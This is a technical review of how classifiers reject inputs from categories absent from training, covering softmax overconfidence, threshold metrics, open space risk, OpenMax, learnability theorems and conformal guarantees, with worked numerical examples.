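# Rejecting inputs from unknown categories: why high accuracy remains hard, and what this means for the reliability of deployed systems

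## What an unknown-unknown input is and how a system rejects one

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Suppose developers train one on labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and a user then uploads a photograph of an aeroplane. A classifier that is working as designed will label the aeroplane "cat" or "dog", perhaps with a probability of 95%, because those are the only categories on its list.

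This design rests on what researchers call the closed-world assumption, which is that every input the system receives in use will belong to one of the categories in its training examples. *Open-world Machine Learning*, a review by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), describes cases where this assumption fails. A self-driving car may encounter a deer or a hole in the road that its training classes did not include, and a model of lung disease built on older scans may be used on a patient with COVID-19. A safer system would reject such an input, meaning that it would decline to name a category and would pass the input to a fallback, such as a doctor or a routine that slows the car. It is hard to do this reliably for categories that nobody thought of without also rejecting inputs that the system is meant to handle.

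### Known classes, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A known class is a category that the builders want the system to recognise and have labelled examples of. Here, the known classes are cats and dogs. A known unknown is an input from any other category that the builders foresaw and collected examples of, so that they could train or tune the system to reject it. If they add pictures of rabbits, horses and empty sofas under the label "other", those pictures are known unknowns. An unknown unknown is an input from a category that is not a known class and does not appear in the training or tuning data. The aeroplane is an unknown unknown for the original cat-and-dog classifier.

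*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) traces the vocabulary of knowns and unknowns to a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, about things we know we know, things we know we don't know, and things we don't know we don't know. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adds the fourth combination, the "unknown known", which is a class for which the builders have a description but no examples.

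A practical limit on collecting data separates the two kinds of unknown. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) point out that builders can always train an "other" class on things that do not interest them, but cannot train on every possible unknown object. Which kind of unknown an object is depends on what the system has been trained on, not on the object itself. In one face-recognition test used in *LORD* (Koch, Riess and Köhler, 2023), the system learns to recognise 610 people and is also given one photograph each of 1,070 people it should reject. A stranger outside both groups is an unknown unknown for that system until somebody adds the stranger's photograph to the second group.

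The unknown categories used for testing must be kept out of tuning as well as training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a widely used test suite for rejection methods, that researchers had often chosen a method's settings using the same unknowns they then tested it on. In the first version of the suite, some categories of training outliers overlapped with the test categories, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

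Large pretrained networks make it even harder to say which categories are unknown. Koch and colleagues start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They concede that ImageNet already covers all the categories in one of their tests, but they still consider the test fair, partly because the image resolutions differ and partly because the classifier on top is never trained on ImageNet. This is debatable, because on the strict definition a category that shaped the network's features is not an unknown unknown.

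### Two other meanings of the same words

Some authors sort inputs by what the model outputs instead of by what the builders had. Mundt and colleagues define known unknowns as instances that a model cannot predict confidently, and they include overconfidence in their description of unknown unknowns. By that definition, an aeroplane that the model labels "dog" with 55% confidence is a known unknown, even if nobody ever thought of aeroplanes. But as Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown*, "uncertain is not unknown". A model can be unsure about a badly lit dog and sure about an aeroplane.

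A third usage covers confident errors of any kind. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a hate-speech classifier misclassified, with the largest bonus for pages where the classifier was most confident in its wrong answer. They called these confident errors unknown unknowns. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* uses the term the same way.

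*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how an unknown unknown differs from an input from a new category. In its hypothetical example, the training set contains black dogs and white and brown cats. A model can separate the two classes perfectly by colour, so it labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The correct output is "dog", which is a known class, so even a flawless detector of new categories would accept the picture.

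The meanings overlap, which is probably why people don't notice when they are mixed. For example, an aeroplane labelled "cat" with 95% confidence fits both the first and the third. But a method that finds confident errors on white dogs may still miss aeroplanes. From here on, "unknown unknown" is used only in the first sense, a category absent from training and tuning.

### From a picture to a probability

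Inside a neural-network classifier, most of the network serves as a feature extractor. It turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which training shapes so that they help to tell the known classes apart. A final layer combines the features into one number per known class, called a logit; a higher logit for "dog" favours the answer "dog". The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ known classes into probabilities:

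$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the possible numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. No term stands for "none of these", so the known classes share all the probability, whatever the picture shows. With two classes, the larger share is always at least 50%.

Softmax also discards information that might have helped. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of its fraction by the same factor. Logits of 0.2 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog" give "dog" a probability of 95.3%. Logits of −10 and −7 give the same probability, though they could mean that the picture matches both animals poorly, and the dog slightly less so.

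Strange inputs seldom produce roughly equal probabilities, which with a thousand classes would each be tiny. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small lead in one logit becomes a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. Mundt and colleagues show a clothing classifier that labels an owl a T-shirt with very high confidence.

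Adding an "other" class lets a softmax classifier label an aeroplane as "other" instead of assigning it to a known category. But the network learns that class from its training examples, and training on rabbits and sofas may do little to help it recognise aircraft as "other".

### A score, a threshold and a rejection

A system can reject unfamiliar inputs by scoring how familiar each input looks and comparing the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system outputs the most probable class; otherwise it rejects the input. (Some methods score unfamiliarity instead and reject inputs above the threshold.) Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which later work uses as the baseline. It needs no retraining and no examples of unknowns.

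Take four pictures and a threshold of 0.90. The logits are invented; the rest is arithmetic.

| Picture | Logit "cat" | Logit "dog" | Maximum softmax probability | Result at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clear photograph | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.982 | accepted as dog |
| Dog, bad light | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.731 | rejected, wrongly |
| Aeroplane A | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.690 | rejected, rightly |
| Aeroplane B | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.953 | accepted as dog, wrongly |

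With the threshold lowered to 0.70, the system accepts both dogs and still rejects aeroplane A, but it also accepts aeroplane B. With the threshold raised to 0.97, it rejects both aeroplanes but still rejects the badly lit dog. No threshold gets all four right, because aeroplane B scores higher than the badly lit dog. Separating them requires a different way of computing the score.

The baseline works better than the 91% score for noise might suggest, because a threshold depends on the order of the scores, not on whether they are accurate probabilities. In the same digit experiment, a real digit outscored a sample of noise about 90% of the time. The method came much closer to guessing on a language task, where a system that had learned grammar from newspaper text was tested on text from blogs. Newspaper text outscored blog text 61% of the time.

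Builders commonly set the threshold using only known inputs. They hold back some labelled photographs of cats and dogs and choose the cut-off that accepts, say, 95% of them. The system should then reject about 5% of the cats and dogs it sees in use, provided they resemble the ones held back, but the builders still don't know how many unknowns it will accept. Measuring that takes examples of unknowns, and once the builders tune the threshold on them, those examples become known unknowns. Bendale and Boult find an absolute threshold hard to calibrate for their own detector because the right value depends on the unknown unknowns.

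### Two error rates, two summaries and a trap

The unknown acceptance rate is the share of inputs from unknown categories that a system wrongly accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of inputs from known classes that it wrongly rejects. In the table, both are one in two at a threshold of 0.90. Accepting the badly lit dog but calling it a cat is an ordinary classification error, which neither rate includes.

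Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so researchers compare methods with summary measures. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group accepted against the share of the other as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen unknown input as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has four pairings of a dog with an aeroplane, and the dog has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

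The second summary, FPR95, is measured at a single threshold, the one at which the system accepts 95% of inputs from known classes. It is the share of unknown inputs that the system also accepts at that threshold. FPR stands for "false positive rate". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a detector named ODIN, counts known inputs as positive, so a false positive is an unknown input that the system accepts. Readers who know the term from medicine or fire alarms will expect the reverse, a known input wrongly flagged as unknown.

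Some papers use the reverse definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unknown inputs as positives, so it sets the threshold to catch a given share of them and then counts the known inputs wrongly flagged as unknown. The OpenOOD suite switched from treating known inputs as positives in *OpenOOD* (2022) to treating unknown inputs as positives in version 1.5. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found unacknowledged swaps between the two calculations in papers that cite one another.

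A detector's FPR95 can depend heavily on whether known or unknown inputs count as the positive class. Suppose a detector's familiarity scores are normally distributed, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 for known inputs, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for unknown ones. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, the detector also accepts about 25% of unknown inputs. At the threshold that rejects 95% of unknown inputs, it also rejects about 61% of known inputs. A paper could report either number as the detector's FPR95.

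AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, as long as the score's sign is flipped when the groups are swapped. For this detector it is about 0.91, which sounds high for a system that accepts a quarter of all unknowns and rejects one in twenty known inputs. From here on, FPR95 means the share of unknowns accepted, as in ODIN and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

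### How strange the input is, and in what way

Any figure for unknown acceptance depends on which unknowns the testers picked. A useful but loose distinction is between near and far unknowns. Near unknowns closely resemble the known classes, as a wolf or a fox would for the cat-and-dog classifier. Far unknowns, such as the aeroplane or a page of text, hardly resemble them.

For a small classifier of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of other individual objects as near unknowns, and digits, textures and scenery as far ones. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this approach, so there they group the test sets by how hard the unknowns are to detect, which makes the "near" group harder by definition. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists the nature photographs of the iNaturalist collection as near unknowns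 for ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues list them as far.

An input can also look unfamiliar without belonging to a new category. Under covariate shift, inputs look different but their correct categories stay the same, as when images come from a new camera, are taken in fog, or are drawings instead of photographs. Semantic shift occurs when new categories appear. A blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang and colleagues say, so a system that rejects it has made a false rejection.

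In practice, new categories and changes in the appearance of images often occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a standard test in which a detector must tell ImageNet images, mostly photographs of objects, from Places images, which show scenes. The two sets differ in both categories and general appearance, so we can't tell from a good score which difference the detector picked up.

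In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) expect most classifiers to handle changes in appearance and to reject only inputs from new categories. They allow that a medical image classifier may reasonably reject any input that departs from its training data, whatever the cause.

### Neighbouring research fields

Several research communities work on rejection under different names. In open-set recognition, a system must classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject all others. Researchers usually test this by splitting one dataset, training the system on some of the categories and holding back the rest as unknowns. The theory centres on open space risk, roughly the risk of labelling an input that is far from every training example.

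Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Its tests usually take the unknown inputs from other datasets. Yang and colleagues regard OOD detection and open-set recognition as the same problem in most classification work, and Wang and colleagues found that methods that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

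Anomaly detection treats everything normal as a single group and looks for departures from it. It doesn't need to identify which normal class an input belongs to. A typical example is a factory camera that looks for scratched parts. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) write in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the training data for anomaly detection may contain a few anomalies that nobody has removed.

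The classical reject option is older than all of these. It lets a classifier withhold an answer when no known class is clearly the most likely, and Chow's rule sets the cut-off by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for withholding. The reject option was designed for inputs like the badly lit dog. Bendale and Boult describe a threshold on softmax probability as a similar device, which rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. In their experiments, only a small fraction of unknown inputs produced predictions uncertain enough for the threshold to reject.

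## What theory says can and cannot be guaranteed

Suppose a detector computes one number, x, for every input, and that for inputs from known classes x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). The operator will accept rejecting up to 5% of known inputs. Each of the three rules below rejects the full 5%, but they reject very different unknown inputs.

| Reject the input if | Share rejected, unknowns from N(2, 1) | Share rejected, unknowns from N(−2, 1) | Share rejected, unknowns close to 0 (standard deviation 0.1) |
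|---|---|---|---|
| x is above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | almost none |
| x is above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 52% | 52% | almost none |
| x is between −0.063 and 0.063 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

No rule with the same allowance beats "x above 1.645" if the unknowns come from N(2, 1), but that rule is nearly useless if they come from N(−2, 1). The rule in the bottom row rejects the most typical known inputs, yet it is the only one of the three that is useful against unknowns that cluster around 0.

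The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result, shows that the best rule rejects the inputs with the highest ratio of the unknowns' probability density to the known inputs' density. *SCOD* (2024), a theoretical paper on classifiers that must also reject unknowns, likewise bases its optimal strategy on this ratio. We can estimate only the denominator from known-class data.

The two-sided rule, which rejects the values that are rarest among known inputs, also assumes something about the unknowns. It is the best choice only if they have a suitable distribution, such as an even spread over a wide range. Which values are rarest also depends on the scale used. If the detector recorded each input's percentile among known inputs instead of x, known inputs would spread evenly from 0 to 100, and no value would be rarer than any other.

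*GradPCA* (2025) includes a "no free lunch" theorem: for any detector and any distribution of known inputs, there is some distribution of unknowns on which the detector does no better than guessing. To prove this, it is enough to consider unknowns with the same distribution as the known inputs. The theorem rules out a detector that works on every distribution of unknowns, but it doesn't establish how hard real unknowns are to detect, since these may not be chosen to defeat the system, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane.

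### Chow's rule and the missing classes

Chow's rule (1970) is the best possible policy for a different problem. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a withheld answer carries a penalty of d. If the most probable class has probability p, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should withhold its answer whenever 1 − p is greater than d. With d = 0.1, it should withhold whenever p is below 0.90, the threshold in the earlier cat-and-dog table. The badly lit dog had a probability of 0.731, so the system should withhold its answer, because answering would carry an average penalty of 0.269 rather than 0.1.

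The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and for that they must take account of every class that could have produced the input. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of class c for an input x as

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

where p(x | c) is how often class c produces inputs like x, and P(c) is how common the class is. Boult and colleagues argue that a system cannot compute this when unknown classes exist, because the sum in the denominator must include them.

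An invented example shows how much the missing term can matter. Let cats and dogs be equally common, and let p(x | k) be 0.001 for cats and 0.019 for dogs. With only those two in the sum, the probability of "dog" is 95%, and Chow's rule accepts the input. Now suppose that one input in ten is an aeroplane, for which p(x | k) is 0.4. The probability of "dog" falls to about 17%. More photographs of cats and dogs would improve those two estimates, but the aeroplane term would still be missing.

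Chow's rule covers only ambiguity between known classes. An input that fits one known class slightly and the others hardly at all isn't ambiguous in this sense.

### Limiting the space in which a system accepts

Scheirer and colleagues took a geometric approach in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Instead of describing the unknowns, they asked how much of the space far from the training examples a classifier still assigns to a known class. They called this the open space risk:

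$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts the input x as belonging to the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, the region far from every training example, and S_O is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples. The risk is the fraction of the accepted volume that lies in open space.

In the one-dimensional example, let the training data lie between −3 and 3, and let the "ball" run from −100 to 100. The rule that rejects only values above 1.645 accepts an interval of length about 101.6, from −100 to 1.645. Of that length, 97 is open space, so the open space risk is 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the ball grows. The two-sided rule accepts only values between −1.96 and 1.96, so its open space risk is zero.

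Linear classifiers have the same problem as the one-sided rule. A linear boundary divides the space into two unbounded sides, so the classifier accepts inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. Softmax doesn't fix this. Bendale and Boult point out that increasing the largest logit raises the probability of that class and lowers the others, so confidence grows as inputs move further from the training data in a direction that increases that logit. A threshold on the probability therefore still accepts an infinite region.

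A compact abating probability model gives each known class a probability that falls ("abates") as the input gets further from that class's training data. The system accepts an input only where this probability is above a threshold. This limits the size of the accepted region (making it "compact"), so the system rejects every input beyond some distance from the training data.

OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's replacement for the softmax layer, applies this idea to a trained network. It works on the activation vector, their name for the list of logits the network produces for an image.

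1. For each known class, the builders average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. They measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiments).
3. For a new image, OpenMax uses the fitted distributions to estimate how likely the image is to be an outlier for each of the ten highest-scoring classes.
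4. It takes away part of each of those logits, more for a likelier outlier, and adds up what it took to make a logit for an extra class, "unknown".
5. It applies softmax to the enlarged list, and rejects the image if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

Suppose that a classifier gives an image of an aeroplane logits of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and that OpenMax estimates an 80% probability that the image is an outlier among dogs. A simplified version of OpenMax that adjusts only the top class moves 80% of the "dog" logit to "unknown". The logits are then 4 for "unknown" and 1 each for "dog" and "cat", which gives "unknown" a probability of 91%.

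Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with 80,000 images: 50,000 from the thousand known classes, 15,000 from categories absent from training, and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks label with near certainty. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no rejection.

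Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk. This guarantee is useful but weaker than it may sound, because open space risk measures the volume of a region, not how often unknowns occur in it, and it excludes unknowns near the training data. The two-sided rule has no open space risk, yet it accepts 48% of unknowns from N(2, 1) and nearly all of those close to 0. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is therefore unlikely to reject an unknown class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another species of shark.

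A bounded risk can still be large. The theorem gives no numerical limit on the size of the accepted region, which depends on the threshold and the fitted distributions. Fitting more of the largest distances made OpenMax reject more unknowns, but beyond 20 it also rejected too many known images. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing such settings by testing them on training images and a sample of images from outside the known classes, which makes that sample known unknowns. They also combined cosine distance with ordinary distance, because cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and would leave an infinite cone of accepted activation vectors.

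The bound also holds only for activation vectors, not for images. A network may give two very different images the same activation vector. In the extreme case where the only feature is an image's average brightness, a narrow range of accepted brightness is a tightly bounded region of feature space, but it contains photographs of every kind of object. Trained networks keep far more than brightness, but they can still discard the information that distinguishes an unknown category from the known ones, and a limit on distance in feature space can't recover it.

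In *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) consider it nearly impossible to bound the risk from unknown classes directly, because the open space is infinite. They instead train a network to keep known inputs at least a set margin away from known unknowns, but this constrains the network only where its builders had examples. Boult and colleagues (2019) grant that many algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, but they still judge current techniques "genuinely insufficient", especially for deep networks.

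### When a system can learn to reject

Whether more data from the known classes could ever be enough to overcome these difficulties is a question for learning theorists, who usually ask whether a problem is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable. It is if some algorithm, given enough training examples, will with high probability find a rule almost as good as the best rule in the family it searches. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, apply this test to rejection. The algorithm trains only on inputs from known classes and must meet this standard for every pair of known and unknown distributions in some specified collection.

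They begin with a condition that any learnable case must satisfy. Let α be the share of unknowns among the inputs in use, R^in(h) the error of a rule h on known inputs, and R^out(h) its error on unknown ones. Then for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1,

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R^{in}(h) + \alpha R^{out}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{out}(h)$$

where "inf" is the lowest value that any rule in the family can reach or approach. The right-hand side lets one rule deal with the known inputs and another with the unknowns. The left-hand side makes a single rule do both jobs. They are equal only if doing one job well costs nothing on the other.

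The condition usually fails when the distributions of known and unknown inputs overlap. For example, suppose known inputs follow N(0, 1), unknown inputs follow N(2, 1), both are equally common, and confusing one known class with another doesn't count as an error. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on known inputs, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unknown inputs, so the right-hand side is 0. But the best single rule, which rejects everything above 1, gets 16% of inputs wrong, so the condition fails. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn to reject across all possible pairs of distributions, unless its family of rules is too limited to offer a choice.

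Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can be impossible even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. This result applies when the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways its rules can divide up a set of inputs, and meets some mild further conditions. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is normally what makes learning possible. They prove similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing the threshold.

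Their positive results add assumptions:

- **A finite number of possible inputs.** If known and unknown inputs never overlap, a large enough network can learn to reject. Every digital image format meets the finiteness condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so in practice this promises very little.
- **Unknowns that are not too concentrated.** In a half-and-half mixture of known and unknown inputs, the density must stay between fixed limits throughout some region. This stops the unknowns from piling up in an arbitrarily small spot. Some rule in the family must also make no errors at all.
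- **A gap between known and unknown inputs.** Learning is possible if every unknown lies more than some distance τ from every known input, the inputs fill a bounded space, and the family of rules is suitable. Fang and colleagues use this as their definition of far unknowns. They leave near unknowns, which may overlap with known inputs, as an open question.

*SCOD* reaches a similar negative result for the combined task of rejecting unknowns and withholding doubtful answers. It calls it "futile" to try to learn that task from known data alone without any assumption about the distribution.

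These theorems seem hard to reconcile with detectors that do fairly well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, suggest that part of the conflict comes from the definition of learning. PAC learning is normally uniform, meaning one sample size must be enough for every distribution in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learning, in which the algorithm must eventually stop and return a good rule, but the amount of data it needs may depend on the distribution, with no limit known in advance.

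The weaker definition makes several cases learnable. If a known gap τ separates known from unknown inputs, the algorithm can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown, and it rejects fewer known inputs as the training set grows. Uniform learning also requires the known inputs to lie in a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain the same pattern without a gap if the two groups don't overlap and the density of one changes smoothly enough, at a rate the designer knows. Their result covers some unknowns that lie close to known inputs, a case Fang and colleagues had left open.

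Even non-uniform learning is impossible if all we know is that the known and unknown inputs don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri show this with a family of rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all the unknowns fall on a single number, some rule in the family is perfect, but a learner can't identify it from a finite sample of known inputs. The family has a VC dimension of 1, so the example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a learnable family of rules is enough whenever a perfect rule exists.

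For non-overlapping groups in general, Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learning method has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some case, where α is the share of inputs that are unknown. If 10% of inputs are unknown, this minimum is 9%. A system with no detector accepts everything and gets 10% wrong, so in the worst case a detector may barely reduce the error.

The reply by Garov and Chaudhuri explains persuasively why practice can go better than the impossibility theorems suggest, but it is less help to an operator. The rule for far unknowns needs a value of τ, and an operator can't tell from known-class data how close the nearest unknown will come. The rule may also need a huge training set, unless the known inputs fill only a thin part of the feature space. Covering a cube ten times as wide as one of the accepting balls takes at least 10^d balls in d dimensions, so at least 10^100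 with a hundred features.

### Guarantees on one error rate at a time

Some methods do offer numerical guarantees, but each covers only one of the two error rates. Conformal tests cover false rejection. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with a familiarity score from any detector trained on known inputs. They then score n further known inputs, the calibration set, and compare each new input x with those:

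$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration inputs that score no higher than } x}{n+1}$$

If 20 of 999 calibration inputs score no higher than the new one, u is 21/1000, or 0.021. A system that rejects whenever u is at most 0.05 would reject this input.

If the new input belongs to a known category and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. Its chance of ranking among the lowest 50 is therefore at most 5%, whatever the score measures. This guarantee requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that condition can fail when the camera changes. *ConfHit* (2026) states the same requirement for conformal tests.

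The guarantee applies only to known inputs. In the one-dimensional example, a conformal test can use a score that falls as x rises, or one that falls as x moves away from 0 in either direction. Both keep false rejections to 5%, but the first rejects about 0.01% of unknowns from N(−2, 1) and the second about 52%. Even a random number used as the score would meet the guarantee, but it would reject only 5% of unknowns.

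The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. With 99 calibration inputs, the true false rejection rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the operator has only one set. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that holds, with a chosen probability, for the particular set in use. In their experiments, using this guarantee sometimes meant detecting fewer outliers.

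Testing many inputs against the same calibration set creates another problem, because one unlucky set affects every result. Fisher's test, a standard way to pool evidence about whether a batch contains any outliers, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Bates and colleagues calculate that for large samples, with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, it does so 20.5% of the time. They prove that another standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, still limits the expected share of flagged inputs that come from known categories, but a system could meet that limit by flagging nothing.

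To control unknown acceptance, a method needs some information about the unknowns. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, get it from unlabelled data. Their motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects. The scientists have a clean sample of known species and an unsorted sample that also contains other species, and they can estimate what share of the unsorted insects is new. Call that share α. For any unfamiliarity score t, let F₀(t), F_a(t) and F_m(t) be the fractions of known, new and unsorted insects that score t or less. The unsorted sample is a mixture, so

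$$F_m(t) = (1-\alpha)F_0(t) + \alpha F_a(t), \qquad F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose α is 10%, and 95% of known insects and 90.5% of unsorted ones score t or less. Then F_a(t) is (0.905 − 0.855)/0.1, or 50%, so a threshold at t would miss half of the new species' specimens. The scientists can lower t until the estimated miss rate is small enough, without identifying any of those specimens.

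Dividing by α magnifies any sampling error. If the 90.5% had come out as 91.5%, the estimated miss rate would have been 60%. The theorem therefore requires large samples. When the method aims to reject 95% of unknowns, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that it rejects at least 90% takes about 315,000 inputs in each sample if α is 10%, and about 35 million if α is 1%. Liu and colleagues found in simulations that smaller samples than the formula requires can be enough, although the method fell short of its target when samples were small and unknowns were few.

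This method gives no guarantee on false rejections, so a poor detector can meet the target for unknowns by rejecting many known inputs. With a target of rejecting 95% of unknowns, the false rejection rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on standard datasets from outside computer vision.

The guarantee doesn't require the exact value of α. An upper bound is enough, provided that unknown inputs tend to score as more unfamiliar than known ones. But when Liu and colleagues overestimated α by at most one percentage point, false rejections rose by between 1 and 33.6 percentage points. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) compared nine ways of estimating α from data. Several gave usable estimates, but the guarantee no longer applies if an estimate falls below the true value.

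The theorem also assumes that future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the unsorted sample, so it does not cover a species that arrives in the river next year. Data from the species it does cover was already used to set the threshold, so on a strict definition those species are not unknown unknowns, even though nobody has named them. Liu and colleagues add that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs that exploit the detector's weaknesses.

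## Experiments on what rejection scores measure

Every detector's score relies on an assumption about the unknown inputs it will meet. Rejecting inputs with low confidence works if new categories leave the classifier unsure, and rejecting inputs with unusual features works if new categories produce such features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions and several others. They concluded that nobody should expect a classifier trained only on the known classes to recognise a new one.

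### Scores computed from the outputs

The maximum softmax probability ignores the overall level of the logits. Two popular alternatives keep it. One is the maximum logit, which is just the largest number on the list. The other is the energy score, which combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the table below shows −E, where a higher value means a more familiar input. It uses the pictures and invented logits from the earlier cat-and-dog example.

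| Picture | Logits (cat, dog) | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clear photograph | 1.0, 5.0 | 0.982 | 5.0 | 5.02 |
| Dog, bad light | 2.0, 3.0 | 0.731 | 3.0 | 3.31 |
| Aeroplane A | 0.3, 1.1 | 0.690 | 1.1 | 1.47 |
| Aeroplane B | 0.2, 3.2 | 0.953 | 3.2 | 3.25 |

Softmax and the maximum logit both rank aeroplane B above the badly lit dog. Energy ranks the dog slightly higher, because it adds up the evidence for both animals and a badly lit dog looks a bit like each. A threshold of 3.28 on −E would get all four pictures right.

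*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) writes out how the scores are related:

$$\log p_{max} = z_{max} + E(x)$$

Known inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy than unknown ones, and these differences partly cancel in the softmax score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example in which a known image and a photograph of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

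The earlier ODIN detector divides the logits by a large constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. It also alters each image slightly to widen the gap between known and unknown inputs. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), follow-up work found that the temperature was the main reason ODIN worked, because it makes the softmax score roughly a comparison of raw logits.

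Li and colleagues group all these scores together as measures of the model's uncertainty about which known label to assign. This description fits softmax better than it fits energy or the maximum logit, which also depend on how strongly the input matches any known class. But all the scores have the same two problems.

First, known inputs can be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its thousand classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and tested how well rejection scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from categories outside the thousand. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

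The second is that unknown inputs can produce confident predictions. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. Larger ImageNet classifiers did no better than chance at rejecting striped textures. The maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of unknowns (ImageNet-OOD, textures and the nature photographs of iNaturalist). The maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the predicted probabilities also averaged over 60%.

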